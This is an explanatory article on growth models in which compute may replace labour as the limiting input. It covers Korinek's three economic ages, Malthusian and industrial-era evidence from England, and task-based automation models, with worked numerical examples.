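# Growth models in which computation takes over from labour as the limit on output

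## What does it mean for an input to limit an economy's output?

Growth theory explains how much an economy produces and why that amount rises over time. Economists have recently applied it to an economy in which machines with enough compute can do any work that people now do. Compute means computational resources, measured in operations per second or in total operations. Economists use these models to study how fast output would grow, what workers would earn and how much income would go to the owners of machines. The answers depend largely on which input would be scarce once human work no longer was.

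An input is anything that goes into production, such as land, labour, machines or energy. An input limits output when it is so scarce that adding more of the others raises output very little. A bakery with one oven and ten bakers bakes hardly any more bread after it hires an eleventh. A second oven would let it bake much more, and the bakery would pay well for it. Economists also call a limiting input a binding input or a bottleneck.

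### The vocabulary of growth models

A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The textbook version is

Y = A · F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. A higher A means more output from the same inputs. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale: twice as much of every input yields twice the output.

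The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product. A firm that paid a worker more than the worker added would lose money, and if it paid less, a rival would hire the worker away. With constant returns to scale, payments at these rates add up exactly to total output, so a larger share for one input means a smaller share for the rest. The labour share is the part of output that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts its projections from a labour share of 60 per cent.

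The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more machines per worker, then σ is about 0.5. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output, whereas above 1 the plentiful input can largely make up for the scarce one.

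The last distinction is between reproducible and fixed inputs. Machines are reproducible because the economy can make more of them by spending output on them. Land is fixed because the economy cannot make more of it. Labour is harder to classify because the population does grow, but firms that need more workers cannot produce them as they can machines. Much of what follows depends on whether labour is treated as reproducible or fixed.

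### An example with two inputs

Take σ = 0.5 and give machines and labour equal weight. The standard formula for a constant elasticity is

Y = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and with σ = 0.5 it shrinks to

Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L).

With 100 machines and 100 workers, output is 100. Doubling the machines raises it to 133, and ten times as many machines raise it to 182. As the number of machines grows without bound, the term 1/K approaches zero and output approaches 200, which is twice the number of workers. Only more workers or better technology can raise that limit.

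As machines are added, the wage rises and the return on each machine falls. In this formula a worker's marginal product is Y²/(2L²), which starts at 0.5, rises to 0.89 when the number of machines doubles, and approaches 2 as the number of machines grows without bound. A machine's marginal product falls from 0.5 to 0.22 with the first doubling. The owners then have twice as many machines, but their total earnings fall from 50 units of output to 44.

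Now let machines do labour's tasks as well. Suppose that one machine does the work of one worker, and that a machine costs the same to build whichever side of the formula it serves. The economy will then put enough machines into labour's tasks to keep the two sides equal. With N machines in all, and N at least as large as L, output becomes

Y = (N + L) / 2.

Nothing on the right-hand side is a ceiling. The table compares the two cases, with 100 workers throughout.

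| Machines | Output if only people do labour's tasks | Wage | Labour share | Output if machines can do them too | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 200 | 133 | 0.89 | 67% | 150 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 400 | 160 | 1.28 | 80% | 250 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1.65 | 91% | 550 | 0.50 | 9% |
| No limit | 200 | 2.00 | 100% | No limit | 0.50 | 0% |

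Once machines far outnumber people, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles output. An economy that spends a fifth of its output on machines that cost one unit each and never wear out can therefore increase its stock of machines by about 10 per cent a year for as long as it keeps spending at that rate. In the original version, the same policy produces slower and slower growth, because by the thousandth machine, one more adds less than 0.02 units of output.

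Workers in the right-hand half of the table are no poorer than they were at the start, but they miss the fourfold rise in wages that scarcity would have brought them, and their share of a growing total shrinks towards zero. In real economies, machines take over some tasks long before others, and they rarely substitute for workers one for one.

### Korinek's three ages

Anton Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, is the economist most associated with this reading of history. He first studied financial crises and turned to the economics of AI in 2015, as Cole (2026) recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. He now also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic announced that he would hold the post while on leave from the university. In June 2026 he gave a keynote at the Bank of England, and his slides, *Transformative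 AI* (2026), stated that the views were his own and were based on research done at Virginia.

Korinek divides economic history into three ages according to which inputs the economy can reproduce. The table pairs this scheme, taken from his slides, with the production functions from his earlier paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). T stands for land, and M for machines that do the work of people (AI compute and robots).

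| Age | Technology | Limiting input | Reproducible input | Production function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Stagnant | Land | Labour | Y = A F(T, L) |
| Industrial | Driving force | Labour | Capital | Y = A F(K, L) |
| AI | Accelerating | None named | Capital and labour | Y = A F(K, L + M) |

The Malthusian age takes its name from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until the food supply limits it. Labour in that age fits the definition of reproducible because people had more surviving children when harvests allowed it. With land fixed, each extra worker added less output than the one before, and population stopped growing when a worker's marginal product just covered subsistence. A better plough or a new crop therefore led, after a few generations, to more people living at the old standard. Land was the valuable thing to own, and Korinek describes the marginal human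 of that age as "dispensable".

In the industrial age production came to rest on machines and labour. Machines could multiply as fast as people were willing to invest, technology kept improving, and the number of workers grew much more slowly than either. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Korinek called labour "the big beneficiary" of this period and said that by some measures the average worker now earns about 20 times as much as at its beginning. (How well the historical record fits this account of land and labour is a separate matter.)

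Korinek claims that workers became valuable because they were scarce. Better technology was also necessary, but the Malthusian case shows that it was not enough. If the number of workers had kept pace with technology, competition among them would have held the wage down. In the left half of the earlier table, scarcity raises the wage in the same way. Workers gain no skill and put in no extra effort, but their wage rises from 0.5 towards 2 because the number of machines grows while the workforce stays at 100.

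Korinek uses the word "bottleneck" more loosely than the example might suggest, and he does not fix σ for the industrial age. A hard ceiling on output appears only when σ is below 1. At σ = 1, with equal weights, output is √(K·L), and doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.41, however many there already are. His account requires only that, with a fixed number of workers, each further machine adds less output than the last. More machines then raise the wage whatever the value of σ. Whether they also raise the labour share depends on σ, and in the √(K·L) case that share stays at one half.

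For the third age, Korinek assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the 2024 paper means AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. He also makes the large assumption that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after. The term L + M, in which a machine replaces a worker perfectly, requires both assumptions, because AI that could do only desk work would leave people as the sole source of physical labour. If both hold, investment could produce labour like any other capital, ending the scarcity that raised wages for two and a half centuries. Korinek therefore expects output to grow faster while the market value of human work declines.

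### What would hold output back next?

The table has "None named" for the third age because Korinek's slide lists a bottleneck only for the first two. In the 2024 paper he writes that if every input is reproducible, no fixed factor is left to hold back growth, as the function F(K, L + M) implies. He does not expect this to describe the actual world for long. Later in the paper he lists inputs that the economy cannot reproduce, above all land, then energy and raw materials such as rare earths. He is unsure how much any of them would limit growth. Expensive land led people to build skyscrapers, nuclear fusion might relieve a shortage of energy, and in the very long run the last fixed input may be matter itself. In the Bank of England slides he also mentions the "human touch" as a bottleneck, though only for the part of the economy that serves people.

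In a research summary, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Korinek classes compute and robots as reproducible inputs, and land, raw materials "and perhaps energy" as fixed ones. His example in the policy paper is an advanced Nvidia chip that then cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it. He was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. On this view, investment ends a shortage of chips just as it ends a shortage of any new machine.

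Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, writes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that human skill was the main driver of output before AGI and that compute takes over that role afterwards. In his model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, and most income goes to the owners of compute.

Korinek and Restrepo both let compute grow rather than treating it as fixed like land, and Restrepo lets it grow without bound. Both conclude that the labour share falls towards zero. They disagree about what determines the supply of compute. In Korinek's account, the economy builds computing machines out of its own output, and it builds more of them when the price of compute is high. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given from outside the model. At any moment the amount is fixed, and firms have to ration it among competing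 uses. He therefore assumes this scarcity rather than deriving it. Korinek supports the opposite assumption here with only one chip price and a confident forecast.

The two-input example can show how much the choice matters for incomes. Suppose the economy has all the ordinary capital it can use, but only enough compute to do the work of 400 people. (This is a variation on the example; Restrepo's own model leaves out ordinary capital.) With 100 human workers, the economy has 500 units of labour and an output of 1,000. A worker's marginal product is 2, four times what it was when anyone could build more machines, because each worker now does work that would otherwise use compute, which nobody can add at will. Workers earn 200 in total and the owners of compute earn 800. If compute grows until it does the work of 9,900 people, output reaches 20,000 and workers still earn 200, or 1 per cent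 of output.

The labour share therefore collapses in both cases, but the cases differ in where the wage settles and who gains from scarcity. If compute is reproducible, its owners cannot keep charging more than it costs to build and run, because high profits attract new builders. The lasting gains from scarcity would go to the owners of whatever the builders cannot make, perhaps sites, power or minerals. If compute itself stays scarce, its owners are in roughly the position of landowners in the Malthusian age. Restrepo suggests that society might treat compute as a public resource, "akin to land or natural capital", and share the returns.

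Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI, since they could always set up a zone without it and produce as they used to. He grants that this argument fails if the economy also needs other finite resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI should also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek considers it possible that the prices of computers, robots and human labour will all fall relative to those of housing, energy and food. Workers could then find housing harder to afford even if their wages still bought as many computers as before.

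## How did the Industrial Revolution move the limit from land to labour?

In Korinek's scheme, land limited output before the Industrial Revolution and labour has limited it since. The first claim rests on an old model that economists have tested in some detail. The second is harder to test, partly because economists and historians disagree about how land stopped being the limit.

### The Malthusian model

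Suppose that an economy makes everything it consumes from land and labour:

Y = A · X^β · L^(1−β)

Here X is the amount of land, L the number of people (all of whom work) and A the level of technology. The exponent β is the weight of land: 1 per cent more land raises output by β per cent. In a competitive market it is also the landowners' share of output. Dividing by L gives income per head:

y = A (X/L)^β

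Since nobody can add to X, income per head falls as the population grows.

For the other half of the model, Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, assume that parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on raising children, so a family with twice the income raises twice as many. At one income, y*, each generation exactly replaces itself. The population grows when income is above y* and shrinks when it is below. Economists often call y* subsistence, though it can be well above starvation because it depends on what a child costs and how much parents choose to spend.

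Setting y equal to y* and solving for L gives the population in the long run:

L* = X · (A / y*)^(1/β)

Better technology raises the long-run population L* but has no effect on long-run income per person y*. With β = 0.5, the exponent 1/β is 2, so doubling A eventually quadruples the population. The table shows the adjustment, starting from 100 people with an income of 1 each.

| Stage | Population | Income per head |
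|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 1.00 |
| Technology doubles | 100 | 2.00 |
| One generation later | 200 | 1.41 |
| Two generations later | 283 | 1.19 |
| Three generations later | 336 | 1.09 |
| Four generations later | 367 | 1.04 |
| Long run | 400 | 1.00 |

Landowners gain the most, because they receive the fraction β of an output that ends up four times as large. A plague has the opposite effect. It leaves each survivor with more land, so incomes rise and people raise larger families until income falls back to y*.

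### What the records show

The best evidence that more people meant lower wages comes from England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) combine the wages of unskilled building workers with population estimates from 1250 onwards. Plagues, above all the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before about 1600. They estimate from the change between the 1340s and the 1360s that a 1 per cent fall in population raised the wage by 0.7 per cent. Land rents also fit the model, since Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, find that they rose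 and fell with the population from 1450 to 1800.

The return to subsistence took much longer than the table suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that pace, the population needed 116 years to recover half its losses from a plague, or 354 years if the number of days people worked each year is assumed constant. Because population responds so slowly, steadily improving technology can raise wages faster than population growth lowers them. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade doubles the wage in the long run, even though land is as scarce as before. Scarce land could hold wages at subsistence only if technology stood still for centuries, as it apparently did in England before 1600.

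Ashraf and Galor looked for the same pattern across countries. If the model is right, places with better land or more advanced technology should have been more crowded in the past but no richer. They measured land quality by soil, climate and the share of land that farmers can plough. They measured technology by the time since farming began in each place, reasoning that early farmers had a head start in later advances such as writing and metalwork. Because some unknown trait might have produced both early farming and dense settlement, they also isolated the part of the head start that came from geography in their analysis of density, using the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate.

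The data for the year 1500 cover both income and population in 31 countries. Land that was 1 per cent more productive went with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.04 per cent more income per head. A 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent higher population density and 0.16 per cent higher income per head. Neither effect on income was statistically different from zero, and the years 1 and 1000 gave similar results. Failing to find an effect in 31 countries does not prove that there was none, but for land the margin of error rules out an income effect much above 0.09 per cent, still far below the effect on density.

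The population data are weak. They come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, considers most of the atlas's figures before 1500 little more than guesses. For every year before 1900, McEvedy and Jones set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's. They often estimated a place's population from how many people they thought its economy could support, and in those cases a finding that productive places were crowded partly reproduces their assumption. Ashraf and Galor also had to split regional totals among modern countries, which they did by assuming equal density across each region. They got the figures for three-quarters of their countries in the Americas this way.

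Angus Maddison's income figures raise a similar worry. If he had filled gaps by assuming that preindustrial societies were all about equally poor, the lack of an effect on income would be an artefact of that assumption. Ashraf and Galor acknowledge the problem, note that Maddison denied working this way, and report that their results hold up under checks designed to address it. The English evidence still deserves more weight because it rests on recorded wages and, from about 1540, on a population series historians built from counts of births and deaths.

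### A technology that does without land

Hansen and Prescott explain the escape from land with two ways of making the same good. Farms use capital, labour and land, whereas factories use only capital and labour:

Farm: Y = A_farm · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · X^0.3

Factory: Y = A_factory · K^0.4 · L^0.6

Both technologies improve at a constant rate from the beginning, whether or not anyone uses them. In each 35-year generation, farm productivity rises by 3 per cent and factory productivity by 52 per cent, a rate that Hansen and Prescott chose to match growth after the Second World War. At the start, factories are so unproductive that nobody builds one.

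An entrepreneur will open a factory once it can make a unit of output for less than the unit sells for. This requires

A_factory > (r / 0.4)^0.4 · (w / 0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side is the cost of the cheapest mix of workers and machines that would make one unit if A_factory were 1. As long as everyone farms, population growth absorbs each improvement in farming, so w and r stay constant and the right-hand side does too. The left-hand side grows by half in every generation and must eventually overtake it. Suppose that the workers and machines needed for one unit of factory output at first cost as much as eight units are worth. After five generations factory productivity has risen 8.06 times, and the first factory makes a profit. The industrial revolution in this model needs no change of policy or habits, and no sudden burst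 of invention.

Workers and capital then leave farming until they would earn the same inside and outside it. Some farming always continues, because land has no other use in the model and its rent adjusts until farming pays. In the simulation, the farms' share of capital and labour drops below 1 per cent after three generations. Landowners receive 0.3 of farm output, so their share of total income is 0.3 times the farms' share of total output, and both fall towards zero.

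Hansen and Prescott compare this with the value of American farmland, which equalled 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870, 37 per cent in 1929 and 9 per cent in 1990. They think the 1990 figure would have been below 5 per cent without farm subsidies. These figures measure the land's sale value rather than its yearly income, and they exclude urban land. They are good evidence that farmland lost importance, but weaker evidence that land as a whole did.

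In England the change was slower than in the simulation. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the weight of land fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. The 1860 figure was still as high as the one Hansen and Prescott had assumed for the whole era before factories. The estimate depends on rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while capital and population grew rapidly. Imported food would also have held rents down, so some of the estimated fall in land's weight may reflect the use of land in other countries.

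Even so, the falling weight of land in production accounts for much of what looks like faster invention. If Bouscasse and colleagues hold that weight constant, they need productivity growth of 16 per cent a decade after 1800 to explain why wages held up as the population grew so fast, but they need only 5 per cent if they let it fall. They add that the difference can be called either productivity growth or a change in the structure of the economy, depending on how detailed the model is.

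The factory formula also complicates Korinek's claim that workers gained because they were scarce. It contains no fixed input, so doubling both workers and machines doubles output. A larger population therefore no longer lowers incomes, provided that people have time to build machines for the new workers. At any steady rate of population growth, output per worker grows in the long run by about 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 years. In the simulation, wages rise even while the population doubles within a generation. Only population growth that accelerated forever could have held wages down, and human populations cannot grow that way. Labour is scarce in this model in the limited sense that its supply cannot respond to demand as the supply of machines does.

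### Why population stopped absorbing the gains

Hansen and Prescott take the path of population growth from historical data and say that their theory does not explain why population growth eventually slowed. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, offer an explanation that starts with population size. A larger population produces more ideas and spreads them faster, so technical change speeds up over many centuries. At first this hardly affects families, because farmers' children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling has little value.

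When technology changes quickly, parents' knowledge goes out of date, and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. Parents in this model care about how many children they have and how much those children will earn. Educating a child more takes more of a parent's time, so parents choose to have fewer children and teach them more. Better-educated children then speed up technical change, which raises the value of education again.

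Faster progress also makes parents richer, and richer parents can afford more children. Galor and Weil argue that this effect dominated for a time, which is why population growth rose during early industrialisation instead of falling. In western Europe, population growth was about two-thirds as large as output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40 per cent as large between 1820 and 1870, and 20 per cent as large between 1929 and 1990. In England, births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born at the start of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born around its end.

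The timing fits loosely. Schooling had already more than doubled, to 5.2 years, for people born in the early 1850s, yet fertility in England and Wales peaked only in 1871. Galor and Weil can accommodate the delay, because either effect may dominate at a given moment, but this also makes their theory harder to refute. There are competing explanations. Rising wages for women, for example, made time spent on children more expensive. (Galor and Weil had proposed this themselves in an earlier paper.)

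How much the fall in births mattered depends on how far production continued to rely on land. In Hansen and Prescott's model, production can shift to methods that don't need land, so incomes would keep rising with or without smaller families. In Galor and Weil's model, land remains an input permanently. Each additional person still reduces the land available per person, and the fall in births allows incomes to rise so far above subsistence. The English estimates fall between the two models, with land at about half its earlier weight in production in 1860 and births still high.

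### Coal, dear labour and useful knowledge

Neither model explains why the change happened in Britain or why it happened when it did. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies may have determined whether England or China industrialised first, but they do not model this. Historians have proposed more specific causes, some of which change what it means to say that the limit moved from land to labour.

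The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that energy was the limit that mattered. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from land, as food for workers, fodder for draught animals and wood for fires. The table shows his figures for England and Wales in petajoules, as reprinted by Bouscasse and colleagues.

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
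| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

The country could not have grown enough wood or fodder to replace the coal it burned in 1850. On this account, though, the economy still faced natural limits, because it had switched from relying on what the land could grow each year to relying on an underground deposit that was very large but, like land, could not be reproduced. Abundant energy also seems not to have been enough on its own for rapid growth, since coal already supplied half the country's energy in 1700, a century before rapid growth began.

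The economic historian Robert Allen argues that machines were profitable in eighteenth-century Britain because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. A machine that costs £60 a year and replaces one worker saves money where the worker costs £80 a year, but not where the worker costs £40. British inventors therefore had a reason to develop spinning machines, which saved labour, and steam engines and coke furnaces, which burned coal.

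Allen gives wages the opposite role from Hansen and Prescott. In Hansen and Prescott's condition for opening a factory, a higher wage makes the factory less likely to be profitable, because factories need workers as much as farms do. In Allen's account, a higher wage makes machines more attractive because they replace workers. His account also complicates the order of Korinek's ages, because if British labour was already expensive before the machines arrived, its scarcity was a cause of industrialisation as well as a result.

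Other historians dispute the wage data behind this argument. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned very little, which makes high wages an unlikely reason to invent spinning machines. Historians had also been treating the day rates that London building contractors charged clients as wages, but Judy Stephenson found that the contractors paid their men less. Day wages can also mislead because the number of days people worked varied. Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that the working year shrank sharply after the Black Death and later grew well beyond its old length. Using their figures, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that real incomes rose by 70 per cent between 1270 and 1440, while real day wages rose by 161 per cent. These criticisms weaken Allen's case about high wages more than his case about cheap coal.

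Joel Mokyr mainly credits useful knowledge and a growing conviction that people could improve their lives through science and reason. This would help fill a large gap in Hansen and Prescott's model, which assumes that factory technology improved at a twentieth-century pace for generations before anybody used it. English productivity estimates give Mokyr some support. Bouscasse and colleagues find growth of about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, beginning long before steam power could have mattered much. They think the date fits a change of culture reasonably well, but also fits other explanations such as printing, the Reformation and overseas trade, and they note that cultural theories are hard to date precisely. Allen and Mokyr can both be right, because a machine's price matters only once somebody knows how to build it.

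### How much of the scheme is a finding?

There is fairly secure evidence that land limited output in England before 1600. Wages rose after a large and sudden fall in population, then fell as the population recovered. The same was probably true elsewhere, but the data are too poor to show how strong the effect was. There is also evidence that land became less important during industrialisation, though this change was only about half complete by 1860.

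The claim that labour then became the limit is closer to an interpretation. If labour had simply replaced land as the scarce input, we would expect it to gain most of the weight that land lost. Hansen and Prescott cannot show this, because they had no good early data and set the weight of labour at 0.6 in both technologies, so capital gains everything that land loses by assumption. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that between 1760 and 1860 the weight of capital rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and that of labour from 0.23 to 0.36, so capital gained almost as much as labour did.

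Korinek's account does not depend on labour having set a hard ceiling on output. Neither study can show whether it did, because both use production functions with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1.

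## Why has automation so far raised wages without speeding up growth?

Machines have taken over one kind of work after another for two centuries, yet for most of that time the richest economies have not grown any faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that American income per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. That rate did not visibly change as Americans adopted electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet, or as computers improved so much that a desktop now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s.

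Labour's share of income was also fairly steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a roughly constant growth rate and labour share as the two "Kaldor facts", after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. The average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so if the share is constant and output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, the average wage also grows by 2 per cent a year.

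The second fact has held less well lately. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses data for American private business in which the labour share was 65 per cent in 1950, 67 per cent in 2000 and 58 per cent in 2023.

Real economies automated some tasks and left others to people, and the boundary kept moving. Neither half of the earlier example with 100 workers fits this history. Wages rose but growth died out when only people could do labour's tasks, while growth continued but the labour share fell towards zero when machines could do everything. Economists represent this shifting division of tasks with a task model, in which output is made from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

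### One task at a time

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) studies inventions that save labour but need more capital, and finds that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Such machines are profitable only where wages are high, as in Robert Allen's account of British spinning machines, and wages are high where productivity is already high.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put Zeira's model in a simple form. Output comes from n tasks:

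Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

The exponents are the weights of the tasks and add up to 1. A worker produces one unit of a task, and once someone has automated the task, one unit of capital does the same. If firms assign workers and machines sensibly, the whole expression reduces, apart from a constant, to

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is now the combined weight of all the automated tasks. It is also the share of income that goes to capital. If A grows at rate g and the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, output per worker eventually grows at the rate

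g / (1 − α).

The division by 1 − α comes from investment. When better technology raises output by 1 per cent, some of the extra output becomes machines, which raise output by a further α per cent, and so on.

In this model, automation should have changed both Kaldor facts. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If all tasks have equal weight and A grows just fast enough to give 2 per cent growth in 1950, then by 2023 the economy should have been heading for growth of 7 per cent a year, with workers receiving a fifth of income. The task model needs something to offset automation, and economists have proposed two candidates.

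### New tasks for workers

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2018) separates two effects of automation on wages. The displacement effect is that workers lose tasks, so their share of output falls. The productivity effect is that production gets cheaper, so output rises and firms want more labour for the tasks that people still do.

Mediocre automation is worse for workers than automation that works very well, because it displaces just as many of them while adding less to output. Suppose a wave of automation cuts the labour share from 65 to 60 per cent. Wages then rise only if output per worker grows by more than 8.3 per cent. A machine that does a job at a tenth of the old cost might achieve this, but one that is barely cheaper than the workers adds almost nothing to output, so wages fall.

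These two effects can explain why wages rose, but not why the labour share stayed steady. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that with a model in which researchers can either automate an old task or invent a new one that people do better than machines. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction stays constant, and so do the labour share and the growth rate. They expect this balance because when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for workers more profitable.

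Jones and Tonetti doubt that new tasks can explain this. If tasks are complements, adding more essential tasks creates more potential bottlenecks, and output could easily fall. They therefore treat repairing a computer or filling in a spreadsheet as a new way of doing something that firms have always had to do, much as a tractor is a new way of tilling soil. This is partly a choice about what to call a task, but it matters for the future because people can run out of work if the list of tasks is fixed, and may not if new tasks keep being added.

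### Cheap tasks shrink as a share of spending

The second candidate explanation comes from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often become a smaller part of the economy. Farms produce far more than they once did, but farming's share of spending has fallen because food became cheap and people did not buy proportionately more of it. Spending moved towards services whose productivity grows slowly. This shift, known as Baumol's cost disease, makes an economy's growth depend increasingly on activities that are essential and hard to improve.

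Aghion and colleagues put this into the task model by making the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks less than 1. (Zeira's formula has σ = 1, so each task keeps its share of spending however cheap it gets.) Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do. With capital spread evenly over the automated tasks and labour over the rest, σ = 0.5 and no other technical progress, output is

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

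and the two income shares stand in the ratio

capital share / labour share = (β / (1−β))² · (L/K).

More automation raises β and increases capital's share of income. But as machines accumulate, K/L rises, automated tasks get cheaper, and income shifts back towards labour. Whether the labour share rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

Aghion and colleagues show that they balance in the long run if a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks is automated each year. The table shows the case of 1 per cent a year, starting when people do a tenth of all tasks. Capital is fixed at 2.86 times yearly output, the level it settles at if the economy invests a fifth of its output, 5 per cent of machines wear out each year and output grows by 2 per cent a year.

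| Year | Tasks left to people | Output per worker (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 72% |
| 69 | 5% | 3.8 | 3.6 | 68% |
| 139 | 2.5% | 14.9 | 13.9 | 67% |
| 208 | 1.25% | 58.8 | 54.1 | 66% |

Each time the number of tasks left to people halves, output per worker roughly quadruples, which is growth of just under 2 per cent a year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, but the labour share settles at 65 per cent because the few they still do are the expensive ones, and the rest of production cannot go ahead without them.

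Automation helps labour here by concentrating it on fewer tasks. If 100 workers cover ten tasks, each task gets ten workers. When machines take over five tasks, each of the other five gets 20 workers, which has the same effect on output as a larger workforce. Trammell and Korinek note that as long as capital and labour are complements, lasting growth requires technology that lets each worker do the work of more people, and that rich countries have achieved this at a rate of about 2 per cent a year. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, that improvement comes from automation.

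In the table, continuous automation produces all of the 2 per cent annual growth, whereas Zeira's formula implies that automation should add to growth that would happen anyway. If people stopped automating new tasks, output would level off, as it did in the left half of the earlier example. Jones considers a similar reading of the historical record, in which electricity, semiconductors and other innovations kept growth from slowing down.

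The result depends on the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues did not derive. They wrote that economists did not know enough to do so. A footnote in their earlier draft credits Restrepo with showing that the result fails if automation is very fast. With the numbers used for the table, the threshold is automating 7.5 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Above that, investment cannot supply machines fast enough, capital becomes the scarce input, and the labour share falls to zero.

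Automation could also be slower. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive the pace of automation from the data available for each task. In one class of cases, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time, which is eventually slower than shrinking by any constant percentage a year.

Machines also improve at tasks they already do, and when σ is below 1 this lowers capital's share of income. The shares of capital and labour then stay steady only if automation moves new tasks to machines just fast enough to offset the decline. Aghion and colleagues describe constant shares at every date as a "knife-edge" condition. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later built a model in which research drives both kinds of progress and can produce this balance.

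### What happens if half of all tasks become free?

The same arithmetic limits how much very good automation of *some* tasks can raise output. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over all tasks, with σ = 0.5 and an output of 100. Machines then take over half of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity at no cost.

Output stays finite because the other half of the tasks still needs people. If the displaced workers cannot do those tasks and stay idle, output doubles to 200. If they all move over, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and output reaches 400. Raising it further would take more workers, better ones, or machines for the remaining tasks. A task that holds back output because it stays slow or costly is called a weak link.

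In this example, all income goes to the people who still have work, because nobody pays for a free task. Each of them earns 4 units, up from 1 at the start, whether or not the others find new work. If the others do not, half the workforce earns nothing.

The size of the gain depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
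| 0.2 | 119 | 238 |
| 0.3 | 135 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 504 | 1,008 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Moving the workers doubles output in every row with a limit, so how easily workers can change jobs can matter as much as σ. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, lets users choose between these two extremes. The default is free movement, which the accompanying paper calls a relatively aggressive assumption about how fast AI will affect the economy.

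Jones and Tonetti make similar calculations for the actual economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent with σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent with σ = 0.3. They then suppose that machines can do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they assume now earns a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by 19 per cent.

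That last number assumes that the displaced workers contribute nothing afterwards. If the displaced half of all labour moved into the other half's jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of 48 per cent. Accountants who become electricians may not do the job as well as existing electricians, so the true gain is probably between the two figures. Even 48 per cent is modest for an economy with unlimited free cognitive work, though it leaves out the effect of any inventions that might result.

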